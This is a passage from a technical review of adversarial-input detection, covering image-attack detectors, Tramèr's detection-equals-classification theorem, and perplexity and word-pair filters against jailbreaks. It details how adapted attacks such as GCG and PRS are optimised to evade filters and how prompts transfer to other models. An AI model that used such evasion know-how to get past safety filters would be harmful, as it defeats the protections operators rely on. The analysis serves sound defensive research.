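Some of the apparent successes came from quirks of the data. One detector worked on digits because the borders of those images are almost always blank and the attacks put faint marks there. An attacker can avoid detection by leaving the borders unchanged. Natural and altered photographs, which have no blank borders, showed no detectable difference. Another detector, related to those that read a language model's activations, used the classifier's internal features to estimate how likely an image was. It scored 80% of altered photographs as more likely than the originals,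 the same kind of reversal as with the house numbers.

The detector that used randomness also shows how easily a tester can overrate a defence by stopping after one attack. It switches off random parts of the classifier and checks whether the label changes. The detector still caught 60% of the images altered by Carlini and Wagner's first adapted attack. They then changed what the search was optimising, and the new attack succeeded 98% of the time.

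### Detection is nearly as hard as classification

Researchers turned to detecting altered images because they couldn't build classifiers that label them correctly, and detection seemed easier. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that it isn't much easier, at least if computing time is unlimited.

The proof treats a detector as a classifier that can also reject an image. A detector is robust at distance ε for a given image if it labels the original correctly and, for every altered version within distance ε, either gives the correct label or rejects it. Any such detector can be used to build a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2.

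Suppose an attacker has moved an image by up to ε/2. The new classifier first runs the detector on the altered image. If the detector accepts it, the classifier uses the detector's label. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of the altered one for one the detector accepts, and uses the detector's label for that image. The search always succeeds, because the original is within range and the detector accepts it. The image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original. Within that distance the detector never accepts an image and mislabels it, so the classifier's label is correct.

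The factor of two also appears in error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at distance ε/2 yields a detector robust at distance ε.

The theorem gives a quick check on published claims. One detector's reported results amounted to 75% accuracy against altered photographs at a distance of 2.9. That would imply a classifier with 75% accuracy at half that distance, 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Of the 14 published detectors that Tramèr examined, 12 implied classifiers far better than any in existence, though none of their papers claimed such a breakthrough. The detectors were probably weaker than reported, mainly because most of the papers had tested them only against fixed attacks.

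The theorem ignores how much computation is needed, which is a major limitation. Searching every nearby image is intractable for a neural network, so a fast, robust detector could exist even if no fast, robust classifier does. Tramèr replies that nobody knows how to turn extra computation into robustness, and that the evidence suggests a shortage of data is what limits robustness. This is a reasonable argument for being suspicious of fast, robust detectors, but it doesn't prove they are impossible.

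The proof also requires a distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The usual measure for a sticker placed on an image, the number of adjacent pixels it covers, doesn't satisfy this. Jailbreaks fit the theorem even less well, because a jailbreaker can write any prompt and doesn't have to stay close to an innocent original. That freedom can only help the attacker, but it means the theorem doesn't directly limit jailbreak detectors.

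### A limit on any single statistic

A simpler bound does apply to jailbreak detectors. Let T be any statistic, such as perplexity. Write P(t) for the share of innocent inputs on which T has the value t, and Q(t) for the share of attacks. A detector that sees only T has to choose a set A of values to flag. Its detection rate is the sum of Q(t) over A, and its false-positive rate is the sum of P(t) over A, so

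detection rate − false-positive rate = Σ [Q(t) − P(t)], over all t in A

This sum is largest when A contains exactly the values that are more common among attacks than among innocent inputs. Adding any other value can only lower the sum or leave it unchanged. The largest possible sum is known as the total variation distance between the two distributions:

TV(P, Q) = Σ [Q(t) − P(t)], over all t with Q(t) > P(t)
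= ½ Σ |Q(t) − P(t)|, over all t

The second line follows because P and Q each add up to 1, so the excess of attacks at some values exactly equals the shortfall at the others. Therefore, for every detector based on T,

detection rate − false-positive rate ≤ TV(P, Q)

Take an invented example in which the statistic has only three values:

| Value of the statistic | Innocent prompts | Original attacks | Adapted attacks |
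|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | 10% | 60% |
| Middle | 25% | 20% | 30% |
| High | 5% | 70% | 10% |

Only high values are more common among the original attacks than among innocent prompts. Flagging them catches 70% of attacks and 5% of innocent prompts, and this gap of 65 percentage points is the largest possible. Among the adapted attacks, middle and high values are each 5 points more common than among innocent prompts, so no detector based on this statistic can have a gap of more than 10 points. Flagging only high values now catches 10% of attacks. Flagging middle values as well catches 40% of attacks, but also 30% of innocent prompts.

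If the attacker matches the innocent distribution exactly, the distance between the two distributions is zero and the detection rate equals the false-positive rate at every threshold. The detector then does no better than flagging prompts at random. Its precision equals the base rate, so if one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, only one in 1,000 flagged prompts is an attack.

The bound covers every rule that uses T alone, so the defender can't get past it with more computing power, a better threshold or a neural network that takes T as its input. The defender has to measure something else. Adding a second statistic never reduces the distance and may increase it, but the attacker can then try to match both. *GPromptShield* (2026) describes the same pattern in attacks on networks that process graphs. Most defences there look for a specific property that distinguishes false connections from real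 ones, and the attacker defeats them by constraining that property during the attack.

### Passing the detector with an attack that still works

The bound describes what happens when an attacker matches the distribution of innocent inputs, but not whether the attacker can do so with inputs that still achieve their purpose. Two studies from 2026 show the difference between these two questions.

In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) attacked detectors that use an image classifier's outputs to recognise unusual images. Under the strongest attack on CIFAR-10, the AUROC of three standard detectors fell to between 0.03 and 0.04, because the detectors scored the altered images as more ordinary than ordinary ones. The total variation distance between the two sets of scores was therefore still large, and a defender could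 have caught most of the altered images by flagging any that scored as suspiciously normal. This defence would have worked only until the attacker aimed for scores in the middle of the range.

Their repair adds random noise to each image 25 times, takes the median score, and also considers how much the scores vary. This raised the AUROC under the same attack to between 0.51 and 0.59, barely better than chance. Even these figures may overstate the method's robustness, because the attack in the main tests targeted the original score rather than the repaired one.

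Attackers can also make ordinary images look unusual, which causes false alarms. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) cites earlier work in which attacks on both ordinary and unusual images significantly reduced accuracy.

The attacker in these tests had an easier job than a jailbreaker, who has to get a prompt past the detector and also make the model comply. The altered image only had to get past the detector, and a picture of a house number is still a picture of a house number after small changes.

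*TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) includes a test with both requirements. Its detector combines three signals from an image classifier, on the theory that an attack that evades one will probably show up in another. Against ten attacks that were not designed to evade the detector, it had the highest average AUROC of 16 detectors on all four classifiers tested, though the averages were only 0.62 to 0.72. Gursoy and Mansard then gave an attacker full access to the detector and let the attacker choose how much weight to put on evasion. They set the threshold to flag 5% of ordinary images and counted the images that both fooled the classifier and escaped detection.

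| Classifier | No weight on evasion | Best weight | Heaviest weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77% | 96% | 24% |
| RegNet | 45% | 97% | 15% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33% | 87% | 20% |
| Swin-T | 16% | 99% | 22% |

With no weight on evasion, the attack fools the classifier but is often detected. With too much, it fails to change the classifier's label, presumably because the search prioritizes making the image look ordinary. With a weight in between, the attack achieved both goals for almost every image. The same altered images also evaded five standard detectors at least 99% of the time, although Gursoy and Mansard hadn't aimed the attack at any of them. Combining signals clearly helped against attackers who ignored the detector but gave little protection against an attacker who tried to evade it.

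How useful a statistic is therefore depends on whether attacks need the property it measures or merely happen to have it. The faint marks on the borders of the digits were accidental, and the attacker lost nothing by avoiding them. If a statistic measured a property that every working attack needed, an attack that matched the distribution of benign inputs would fail. Carlini and Wagner found no such property in altered images.

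A jailbreak detector that attackers can evade could still be worth having if matching its statistic sharply lowers their success rate or makes each attempt take much more effort. With altered images, attackers usually needed only a slightly larger change, which nobody could see. With optimised suffixes, matching the statistic would lower the success rate or lengthen the search, though Boreiko and colleagues measured only a small loss of success. A fluent jailbreak may need no adjustment, because ordinary prose already has ordinary perplexity.

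## The first perplexity filters for prompts, 2023

GCG became public in the summer of 2023, and within about two months two research groups had tried perplexity filters against it. Alon and Kamfonas measured how well perplexity separates optimised suffixes from ordinary prompts. Jain and colleagues ran a similar test and then let the attacker optimise against the filter too. The success rates in both studies are a poor guide to current systems, because one computed perplexity with a model from 2019 and the other protected small open models that few people would deploy today. But later studies still test versions of their filters, and Jain and colleagues' conclusion about how much compute attacks need affects how strictly detectors should be tested.

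### Suffixes and ordinary prompts under GPT-2

Alon and Kamfonas ran GCG on 67 harmful requests and collected 1,407 prompts. This took 50 hours on one graphics processor, or about two minutes per prompt. They disregarded some prompts that contained only the placeholder text from which the search starts, since these had very low perplexity and didn't work as attacks. All the others had perplexities above 200, most of them above 1,000.

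They also scored 174,923 ordinary prompts from seven collections. Two thirds came from a single set of training instructions, and most of the rest were reading passages, reasoning problems or requests about code. Only 6,994 were messages people had typed to GPT-4, the part of the data closest to a chatbot's real traffic. Short conversational messages often scored high. A few had no perplexity at all, because the formula scores each token given the ones before it, and the single word in a message such as "yes" or "continue" has none before it.

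Alon and Kamfonas labeled prompts by their purpose, regardless of whether they would have worked on any model, because service operators want to find malicious users even when their attacks fail. Their detection rates therefore include some attacks that would not have produced a harmful answer.

To compare detectors they used the F2 score, which combines precision and detection rate:

F2 = 5 × precision × detection rate / (4 × precision + detection rate)

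In terms of counts, this is

F2 = 5 × attacks caught / (5 × attacks caught + 4 × attacks missed + false alarms)

so a missed attack costs four times as much as a false alarm. The threshold with the best F2 score was 997, which they treated as 1,000. They then trained a classifier on two features, perplexity and the number of tokens in the prompt.

| Detector | F2, all attacks | F2, without human-written jailbreaks |
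|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% |
| Perplexity and length together | 94.2% | 99.1% |

### Why length helped

Length is useful because perplexity is much less stable in short texts. Suppose a message has three tokens, two with a probability of 0.01 and one, perhaps a rare surname, with a probability of one in a million. Its perplexity is about 2,150, well over the threshold. If the same surname appears in a prompt with 59 other tokens that each have a probability of 0.05, the perplexity is about 24. A long prompt has to be strange over a considerable stretch to exceed the threshold.

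GCG prompts are fairly long because each one is a complete request plus a suffix, whereas many of the innocent prompts with high perplexity were very short. Adding length as a second measure separates the two groups, which overlap on perplexity alone.

The classifier exploits this by combining many small decision trees, each of which sorts prompts by simple cut-offs. It can pass a three-word message with a perplexity of 2,000 and flag a fifty-token prompt with the same value.

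The classifier caught 355 of the 359 suffix attacks in the test prompts, but none of the 23 handwritten jailbreaks. The handwritten jailbreaks had the perplexity and length of ordinary prompts, so neither feature could distinguish them. Pratap and colleagues later found the same failure on a much larger set.

The F2 score was 94.2% despite this failure because human-written jailbreaks made up only 6% of the attacks in the test. With equal numbers of both kinds of attack and the same detection rates, it would have been about 55%.

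The published scores also allow a rough estimate of the false alarms among the test set's 26,000 or so ordinary prompts. They fit only about one false alarm for the classifier. For the threshold of 1,000 they imply between 20 and 90, a false-positive rate of at most about 0.35%. Alon and Kamfonas still considered false positives a serious weakness of the plain threshold. Because attacks made up less than 2% of the test set, these false alarms would have been between 5% and 20% of everything the threshold flagged.

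These figures probably overstate the classifier's performance. It was trained on GCG prompts and tested on other GCG prompts, many of them probably built on the same 67 requests. The ordinary prompts also came from the same seven collections in training and testing. Alon and Kamfonas acknowledged that data closer to real conversations would have been better.

They didn't test an adaptive attacker. They ran GCG in its default form and noted that its suffixes would probably have lower perplexity if the search optimized for it. They also conceded that their method wouldn't help against attacks with the same perplexity as human text. If a defender adds length as a second feature, the attacker has to match that too, but length is easy to change.

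### Perplexity in a moving window

Length doesn't solve the other problem with averages, which is that ordinary text can dilute a suffix. Take a prompt with 480 tokens of ordinary prose at a perplexity of 20, followed by a 20-token suffix at a perplexity of 5,000. Perplexities average on a logarithmic scale, so the perplexity of the whole prompt is

exp[(480 × ln 20 + 20 × ln 5,000) / 500] ≈ 25

No usable threshold separates 25 from 20.

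Windowed perplexity avoids this by scoring short stretches separately and keeping the highest score. With a ten-token window, at least one window lies entirely inside the suffix and has a perplexity of 5,000, no matter how much prose comes before it.

The length of the window affects the score. If the suffix has only five tokens, a ten-token window also includes five ordinary ones, and the score falls to √(20 × 5,000), or about 316. A shorter window would isolate the suffix but make the score less stable, just as perplexity is erratic for three-word messages. Jain and colleagues cut each prompt into consecutive chunks, so a boundary can also split a ten-token suffix in half. A window that slides forward one token at a time avoids that problem but requires computing more scores.

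Taking the highest score also makes false alarms more likely for long prompts, because one line of code or a foreign name may be enough to flag a whole document. If each ordinary chunk has a 0.1% chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, a prompt with five chunks has a 0.5% chance of being falsely flagged, and a prompt with fifty has a chance of nearly 5%.

### Thresholds and attacks that ignore the filter

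Jain and colleagues tested plain and windowed perplexity filters on five open models with about seven billion parameters each. Each model computed perplexity for its own filter, so the defence didn't need a second model.

The plain threshold was the highest perplexity of any prompt in AdvBench, a standard list of harmful requests, with no suffixes added. The windowed threshold was the highest perplexity of any ten-token window in the same list. These thresholds ensure that the filter reacts only to what the attacker adds and not to the bare request, which the model's safety training is meant to handle. The drawback is that the defender can't directly control false alarms, because one unusual request sets the threshold and innocent prompts have no influence on it.

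Both filters stopped almost all of the original GCG attacks. The plain filter let through 1% of the attacks on ChatGLM and none on the other four models, and the windowed filter let through none. Without a filter, the attack succeeded 96% of the time against Guanaco and 79% against Vicuna.

Windowed perplexity still works well against attackers who don't try to evade it. *LatentBreak* (2025) tested a ten-token sliding window on 13 models, and the success rates of GCG and three other attacks fell to nearly zero. *LatentBreak*'s own attack, which keeps the prompt meaningful, still succeeded at a substantial rate on all the open models.

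### An attack that also aims for low perplexity

In the adaptive test, the attacker knew about the filter. Jain and colleagues changed GCG's objective to reward low perplexity as well as compliance, and varied the weight given to each.

The search could not achieve both low perplexity and a successful attack. As the weight on perplexity increased, the success rate soon fell below the rate for harmful requests with no suffix. At the heaviest weight before that point, almost all the prompts passed the plain filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one, and Jain and colleagues found the suffix about as effective as no attack.

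They then tried shorter suffixes, keeping the weight on perplexity the same. These results are averages:

| Length of suffix | Drew a harmful answer | Passed the ten-token windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 32% | 17% |
| Half | 52% | 32% |
| A quarter | 34% | 27% |

The half-length suffix was more effective and harder to detect, so the first version of the adaptive attack was weaker than an attacker could have made it. The same was true of Carlini and Wagner's first adapted attack on an image detector.

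Jain and colleagues give the two rates separately and don't report how many prompts both passed the filter and drew a harmful answer. If the outcomes were independent, about 17% of the half-length attacks (0.52 × 0.32) would have done both. Without that assumption, the figure could be anywhere from zero to 32%. It may well be towards the lower end, because the suffixes with the lowest perplexity were generally the least effective.

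A filter that cut the attack success rate to 17% would achieve a large reduction, but it would not be a reliable defence. An attacker with a private copy of the filter can test prompts before sending them and discard any that fail, which takes some computing time but doesn't alert the defender.

The success rates are also hard to interpret because some of the models often complied with harmful requests even without an attack. With no suffix, Vicuna complied with about 5% of the requests, Guanaco with 31%, and Falcon with 78%, more than the 70% that GCG achieved on Falcon.

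A window of ten tokens worked best on average, but the filter's success depended heavily on how the window's length compared with the suffix's, which the defender doesn't know in advance. Two later designs drop the fixed window. In *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) judge each token separately, but treat a badly predicted token as more suspicious when its neighbours are suspicious too. The method therefore tends to flag a continuous stretch of text, however long the attack is. It can also show a moderator which part of the prompt caused the alarm.

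*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) deals with suffixes that read almost like normal text. Such suffixes can match the overall perplexity of ordinary prompts. Windowed perplexity may still spike, but an isolated spike isn't good evidence of an attack, since harmless prompts produce isolated spikes too. The paper's detector uses entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token before seeing it. The detector keeps a running total of how far entropy exceeds its normal level. This total drops back after an isolated spike but keeps growing when the uncertainty lasts, as it does over a suffix.

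Both designs make better use of the model's predictions, but they still measure only how predictable the text is. An attack that is as predictable as ordinary text throughout would also pass them.

### One innocent prompt in ten

Jain and colleagues measured false alarms on AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions for testing chatbots. The plain filter flagged about 6% of these instructions on average and the windowed filter about 9%, though the rates varied widely between models.

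| Model | Flagged by the plain filter | Flagged by the windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Falcon | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Guanaco | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| ChatGLM | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| MPT | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| Average | 6.3% | 8.9% |

The same procedure produced a false-positive rate of 2.5% on one model and 16% on another, as one would expect when a single extreme request sets the threshold. Setting the threshold on innocent prompts would have avoided this, though a higher threshold would have let more of the adapted attacks through.

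These rates are far above the 0.35% or less that Alon and Kamfonas's results imply for a plain threshold. The two studies used different models to compute perplexity, different thresholds and different prompts, so their results don't contradict each other.

Jain and colleagues considered perplexity filtering successful even against an attacker who knew all about it, at least with the search algorithms of the time. But they called it "heavy-handed" on its own, because a service can't refuse one in ten innocent requests. They thought it more useful for deciding which prompts need further treatment, or as part of a wider effort to identify malicious users.

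They also tested paraphrasing, in which another language model rewrites the prompt before the protected model sees it. The rewriting usually removes the suffix. It cut GCG's success rate from 79% to 5% on Vicuna and from 96% to 33% on Guanaco, close to the rates with no attack. It also made answers to ordinary prompts worse, by roughly 10–15% on their measure of quality. That is a large loss to impose on every prompt, but paraphrasing only the prompts that a perplexity filter flags would affect perhaps one innocent user in ten, who would get a slightly worse answer instead of a refusal.

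This arrangement makes false alarms much easier to tolerate, but it doesn't reduce missed attacks, because a prompt that passes the filter never reaches the paraphraser. An attacker with full knowledge can also target the paraphraser. Jain and colleagues showed in one example that GCG could make it reproduce a chosen string word for word.

### The argument from the cost of search

Jain and colleagues were surprised that the adaptive attack failed, because attacks on image detectors had usually achieved a second goal easily. They attributed the difference to the nature of text.

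An image consists of thousands of colour values, and an attacker can change each one slightly. A single calculation of the gradient, the direction in which each value should move, may be enough for a successful attack. With so many values to adjust, the attacker can usually fool a detector at the same time.

Text can't be changed by tiny amounts, because each token is either replaced or left alone. The gradient is only a rough guide to which replacements are worth trying, so the attacker has to test many of them. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are more than 10⁸⁹ possible suffixes of 20 tokens. The attack that Jain and colleagues used made 513,000 model evaluations, enough to test only a negligible fraction of them. A longer suffix gives the attacker more freedom but vastly enlarges the search space, so it doesn't necessarily help when the number of evaluations is fixed.

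This is why they think researchers should limit the attacker's computing power and not insist on robustness against attackers who know everything about the filter. Image research usually limits the size of the change, because the altered picture is supposed to look normal to a person. That limit has no purpose here, because people don't inspect most chatbot prompts.

Keeping the filter secret makes attacks harder still, because the attacker has to optimise against something they can't see. Jain and colleagues pointed out that Apple's Face ID and YouTube's Content ID owe much of their security to secret parameters. They also raised the possibility of proving that any attack on a given filter requires a minimum amount of computation.

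The argument is reasonable because security engineers routinely judge a lock or a cipher by the effort needed to break it. But it assumes that attackers have to search and that searching will continue to take a lot of effort.

The search took more compute than attacks on images, but not much in absolute terms. Alon and Kamfonas needed about two minutes of computing time per prompt, although not every prompt would have worked. Jain and colleagues' attack needed more, but one of GCG's main advantages was that a single suffix could work on many requests and models, so the search didn't have to be repeated for each one. A filter that made the search take ten times as long would probably deter casual users but have little effect on a determined group with a few graphics processors.

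Attackers can also avoid the search. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured attacks by computation, much as Jain and colleagues had proposed, counting the arithmetic operations each attack used before it had succeeded on half of a set of harmful requests. Against a seven-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, GCG needed about 400 trillion operations per request. An attack in which a second language model rewrites the prompt needed 39 trillion, and ready-made templates, mostly framings in ordinary language, needed 23 trillion.

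The gap was wider for larger models. From the smallest to the largest Qwen 2.5 model in the study, the compute needed for GCG rose twentyfold, while the compute needed for the templates rose less than threefold. So the attack that perplexity filters catch best already needed the most compute, and increasing that amount gives attackers another reason to use other attacks.

The comparison leaves out the human effort of writing the templates, though anyone can reuse a template once it is public. Ehghaghi and colleagues didn't adapt any of the attacks to a defence, so their figures don't show how much harder a perplexity filter would make GCG.

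In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the difficulty of searching over text. Carlini and Tramèr, two of the paper's four authors, had earlier exposed the weakness of image detectors. With images, automated search finds stronger attacks than people do, so a defence that survives a good search has passed a meaningful test. *Position* argues that automated search over text is so inefficient that it is close to random, and that the best attacks often come from human experts. When a search algorithm fails to beat a text filter, the most likely explanation may be that the algorithm is weak.

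Rando and colleagues also object to relying on secrecy. They accept that secret and complicated defences have protected users, but outside researchers find them hard to test, so their weaknesses can go unnoticed.

This is a strong reply to the adaptive test of 2023, which showed that one algorithm, with a modified objective, could not combine low perplexity with a working jailbreak. The test could not rule out the existence of such prompts, and the 23 human-written jailbreaks in Alon and Kamfonas's data suggest that they did exist. Those jailbreaks had ordinary perplexity without any search, though Alon and Kamfonas didn't check whether they worked.

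Jain and colleagues cautioned that the weakness of text search "may rapidly change in the future", and that better algorithms would put language models in much the same position as image classifiers.

In February 2024, *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* presented an attack search that ran in about a minute on a single graphics processor. A month later, *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* repeated the adaptive test on a deliberately simple task, getting a model to write the word "purple" when the defence was supposed to prevent it. Plain perplexity perfectly separated the original suffixes from natural prompts on three models, but after the attacker adapted, the attack prompts had a perplexity well below that of the natural ones.

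A forbidden word is a much simpler target than a harmful answer, and this test didn't use windows. But Boreiko and colleagues later used stronger attacks, adapted to a word-pair filter, to overturn the 2023 result for real jailbreaks too. Search algorithms have kept improving since. *Claudini* (2026) describes AI agents that devised new ones, which outperformed more than 30 earlier methods with the same amount of compute.

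## A word-pair filter tested against stronger attacks, 2025

In 2023, Jain and colleagues' adaptive attack could not produce prompts that both had low perplexity and jailbroke the model. Boreiko and colleagues (ICML 2025) think this result misled defenders because the attack was weak. They built a filter that looks for rare word pairs, adapted five attacks to it and ran them against ten models. The filter completely stopped the original version of the strongest attack but hardly stopped the adapted version at all.

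They were more interested in setting a common standard for comparing attacks than in building a product. Under their rules, a jailbreak counts only if it passes the filter and gets a harmful answer from the model.

### Scoring text by its word pairs

An N-gram model predicts each token from the N − 1 tokens before it, using nothing but counts. Boreiko and colleagues chose N = 2, so their model considers only pairs of neighbouring tokens. They counted the pairs in about a trillion tokens of web pages, books, scientific papers, Reddit posts and computer code, and estimated the probability of each token given the one before it:

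P(second token | first token) = (count of the pair + 1) / (count of the first token + size of the vocabulary)

Adding 1 to the count of every possible pair is called Laplace smoothing. Without it, a pair that never occurs in the data would have a probability of zero, and one such pair would give any text an infinite perplexity. The smoothing also increases the denominator by the number of tokens in the vocabulary, here 32,000.

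The filter slides a window of eight tokens along the prompt. Each window contains seven pairs, with probabilities p₁ to p₇, and its perplexity is

(1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/p₇)^(1/7)

The filter flags the prompt if any window reaches 38,276.

Suppose ordinary pairs have a probability of 0.01, and a pair missing from the data has a probability of one in a billion (roughly right if its first token occurs a billion times). A window with one missing pair has a perplexity of 1,000, and a window with two has 10,000, so both pass. With three missing pairs, the perplexity is 100,000, and the filter flags the prompt. An attacker can therefore use a few very strange pairs as long as they are spread out.

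Sequences of three or more tokens worked less well than pairs because most are rare even in a trillion tokens of text, so ordinary prompts look strange too. With a window of eight tokens, the filter caught all 95 GCG suffixes that Boreiko and colleagues used to design it.

They set the threshold so that 99.9% of windows from ordinary text would pass. About 99.9% of the prompts in Alpaca, a separate collection of instructions, also passed. They call this pass rate the "true positive rate" (TPR) because they treat ordinary text as the positive class, whereas most other studies use the term for the share of attacks caught. Here, a TPR of 99.9% means a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and it doesn't measure how many attacks the filter catches.

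The false-positive rate would probably be higher in a real service. The Alpaca prompts are tidy instructions averaging 30 tokens. Tehabsim and colleagues found that a threshold set on such a collection flagged two to three times as many real chatbot prompts as intended. The filter also flags far more prompts in some other languages than in English.

### Five attacks on ten models

The tests used 300 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, and ten open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Eight were versions of Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, and the other two were Starling and Vicuna. Every model received a system prompt, a standing instruction from the operator, that told it to answer safely.

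Two of the attacks, GCG and PRS, produce gibberish. PRS puts the request in a prewritten template and adds a suffix found by random search. The other three are designed to produce more natural text. AutoDAN evolves handwritten jailbreaks, BEAST is the one-minute search published in 2024, and PAIR has one language model rewrite the request until another complies.

The attackers knew the filter and its threshold, and in the adapted attacks they considered only prompts that would pass it. The table gives average success rates over the ten models.

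| Attack | No filter | Filter, original attack | Filter, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| BEAST | 10% | 9% | 10% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 13% |

(Boreiko and colleagues print 9% for the original GCG attack behind the filter, but that is the sum of the ten models' rates. Their mean is about 1%.)

PRS and GCG, the two gibberish attacks, kept most of their success after being adapted to pass the filter, about nine tenths for PRS and more than four fifths for GCG. A defender who tested only the original versions would have concluded that the filter made both harmless. The filter barely affected PAIR and BEAST, whether original or adapted, but those attacks were weak even without it. On average, the adapted gibberish still worked better than text designed to be fluent.

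The filter's effect on PRS varied widely between models. On Llama2-7b, the attack's success rate fell from 82% to 63%, the largest drop. On Llama3.1-8b it fell only from 97% to 96%, and on Starling it didn't fall at all. Gemma-7b was the only model on which PRS succeeded less than half the time, but the rate was already 46% without the filter and fell only to 45% with it. Gemma often began to comply and then refused.

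The first adapted versions of PRS were weaker. Boreiko and colleagues improved them after talking to the attack's designers. If they had tested the filter against only the first versions, it would have looked better than it was.

An automatic judge classified answers as harmful or harmless. To check it, two of the researchers labelled 2,000 answers without knowing which attack or model had produced them. The judge's labels matched theirs 92% of the time. It missed 18% of the answers they considered successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted 4% of the others as successful. Errors of that size matter for the weaker attacks, where the differences are only a few percentage points, but they can't explain the gap between 0% and 82%.

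### The price of adapting

Boreiko and colleagues also tested PRS against windowed perplexity computed by the protected model, the kind of filter Jain and colleagues had used. They set this filter to pass 99.9% of ordinary text too. The comparison covers one model, Llama2-7b, and the first 50 requests.

| Filter | Attack success rate | Median computation per request (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 34 quadrillion |
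| Word pairs | 62% | 52 quadrillion |
| Windowed perplexity from Llama2-7b | 62% | 234 quadrillion |

The prompts that passed the windowed filter also passed a filter that measured the perplexity of the whole prompt, so the attack succeeded 62% of the time against that filter too.

Compared with attacking without a filter, adapting to the word-pair filter took about 1.5 times as much computation, and adapting to windowed perplexity took nearly seven times as much. On hardware that performs 100 trillion operations a second, the median times are about 6 minutes with no filter, 9 with the word-pair filter and 39 with windowed perplexity.

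These medians don't reflect how often the attack succeeds. *TRACE* (2026) proposes a measure that does, the cost per successful jailbreak:

cost per success = average effort per request / attack success rate

Dividing the result by the same figure for the undefended model gives the factor by which the defence multiplies the attacker's costs. When medians replace averages, the word-pair filter raises the cost per success 2.2 times, and windowed perplexity raises it about tenfold.

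### Whether added cost is security

Boreiko and colleagues think the extra computation that windowed perplexity requires adds no real protection, because the attack had the same success rate against both filters. To check a candidate prompt against windowed perplexity, the attacker has to run the whole language model on it, whereas a word-pair score only requires looking up counts in a table. A researcher with a fixed amount of computation may therefore give up before the attack succeeds and conclude that the model is robust, which Boreiko and colleagues call a "false sense of system robustness". *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) gives a similar warning about researchers who lack capable tools for testing their defences.

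The equal success rates are weaker evidence than they seem because Boreiko and colleagues, to save computing time, allowed the attack on windowed perplexity a tenth as many search steps. A full search might have succeeded more often and would have used more computation.

Jain and colleagues had argued that a defense adds security if it makes attacks take more computation, and this view has precedent. As Ehghaghi and colleagues point out, classical computer security rates a system by its work factor, the computation needed to break it, and assumes that the attacker knows the design. By that standard, the extra computation needed to get past the filter counts as security. Boreiko and colleagues also describe it as "security by obscurity", but that phrase doesn't quite fit, because their attacker knew everything about the filter and still had to do the extra computation.

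The sevenfold increase in computation is small. Making a cipher's secret key one bit longer doubles the work of guessing it, so fewer than three extra bits would add as much work. No one has shown that the attack needs this much computation, either. The figure is for the best attack Boreiko and colleagues had, and a better one could lower it.

Attackers who reuse published jailbreaks avoid the computation needed to find new ones. PRS also starts from templates and suffixes that others prepared, and its measured computation doesn't include that preparation. Boreiko and colleagues reply that ready-made attacks won't last because companies will probably fix their models against published prompts. That may be true of a company that watches for them closely, but the protection then comes from the model updates rather than the filter.

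Two recent studies of other attacks found ways to lower perplexity with little extra computation. *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Lawati, Eshra and colleagues, 2026) studied prompts that make a model waste computation by producing very long answers. Making these prompts read more naturally added only 3–11% to the computation on three open models. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) studied malicious instructions hidden in documents that a language model retrieves. A simple change that needed almost no computation brought those documents into the normal perplexity range. Neither attack has to overcome a refusal as a jailbreak does, so lowering a jailbreak's perplexity may take more computation.

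### A stricter threshold

The best evidence for the filter comes from lowering its threshold. When Boreiko and colleagues set it to pass only 95% of ordinary text, PRS struggled to succeed more than 25% of the time on Llama2-7b, compared with 62% at the original threshold. They again used the first 50 requests and averaged over three runs. A stricter filter can therefore substantially hinder even an attacker who knows exactly how it works.

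The stricter threshold produces fifty times as many false alarms. In a service that receives a million innocent prompts a day, the number flagged would rise from about 1,000 to about 50,000. Boreiko and colleagues accept that this might be too many in practice, though a service could use the stricter threshold only to choose prompts for further treatment, as Jain and colleagues had suggested.

It is also unclear how much of the fall from 62% to 25% would remain under a better attack, and the failed adaptive test of 2023 is a reason for caution. Boreiko and colleagues acknowledge that current attacks have trouble under tight thresholds, and they leave the search for an optimal attack to future work.

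A further experiment suggests that the 25% partly reflects Llama2-7b itself. Boreiko and colleagues took prompts optimised against Llama2-7b at various thresholds and sent them to six larger models, including GPT-4o and the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The success rate stayed high at every threshold on most of these models, even where the attack had mostly failed on Llama2-7b. It was lowest on Llama 3.1. A strict filter made it harder to find a prompt that worked on Llama2-7b, but the prompts that passed the filter could still work on other models.

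Boreiko and colleagues nevertheless conclude that perplexity filters run by AI companies could "significantly enhance safety with minimal utility trade-offs". Their own transfer results are hard to reconcile with this. An attacker who can't break one model under a strict filter can still build prompts on that model and use them against another. The companies running the larger models would have to block many more innocent prompts for an uncertain benefit.

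### How the adapted prompts changed

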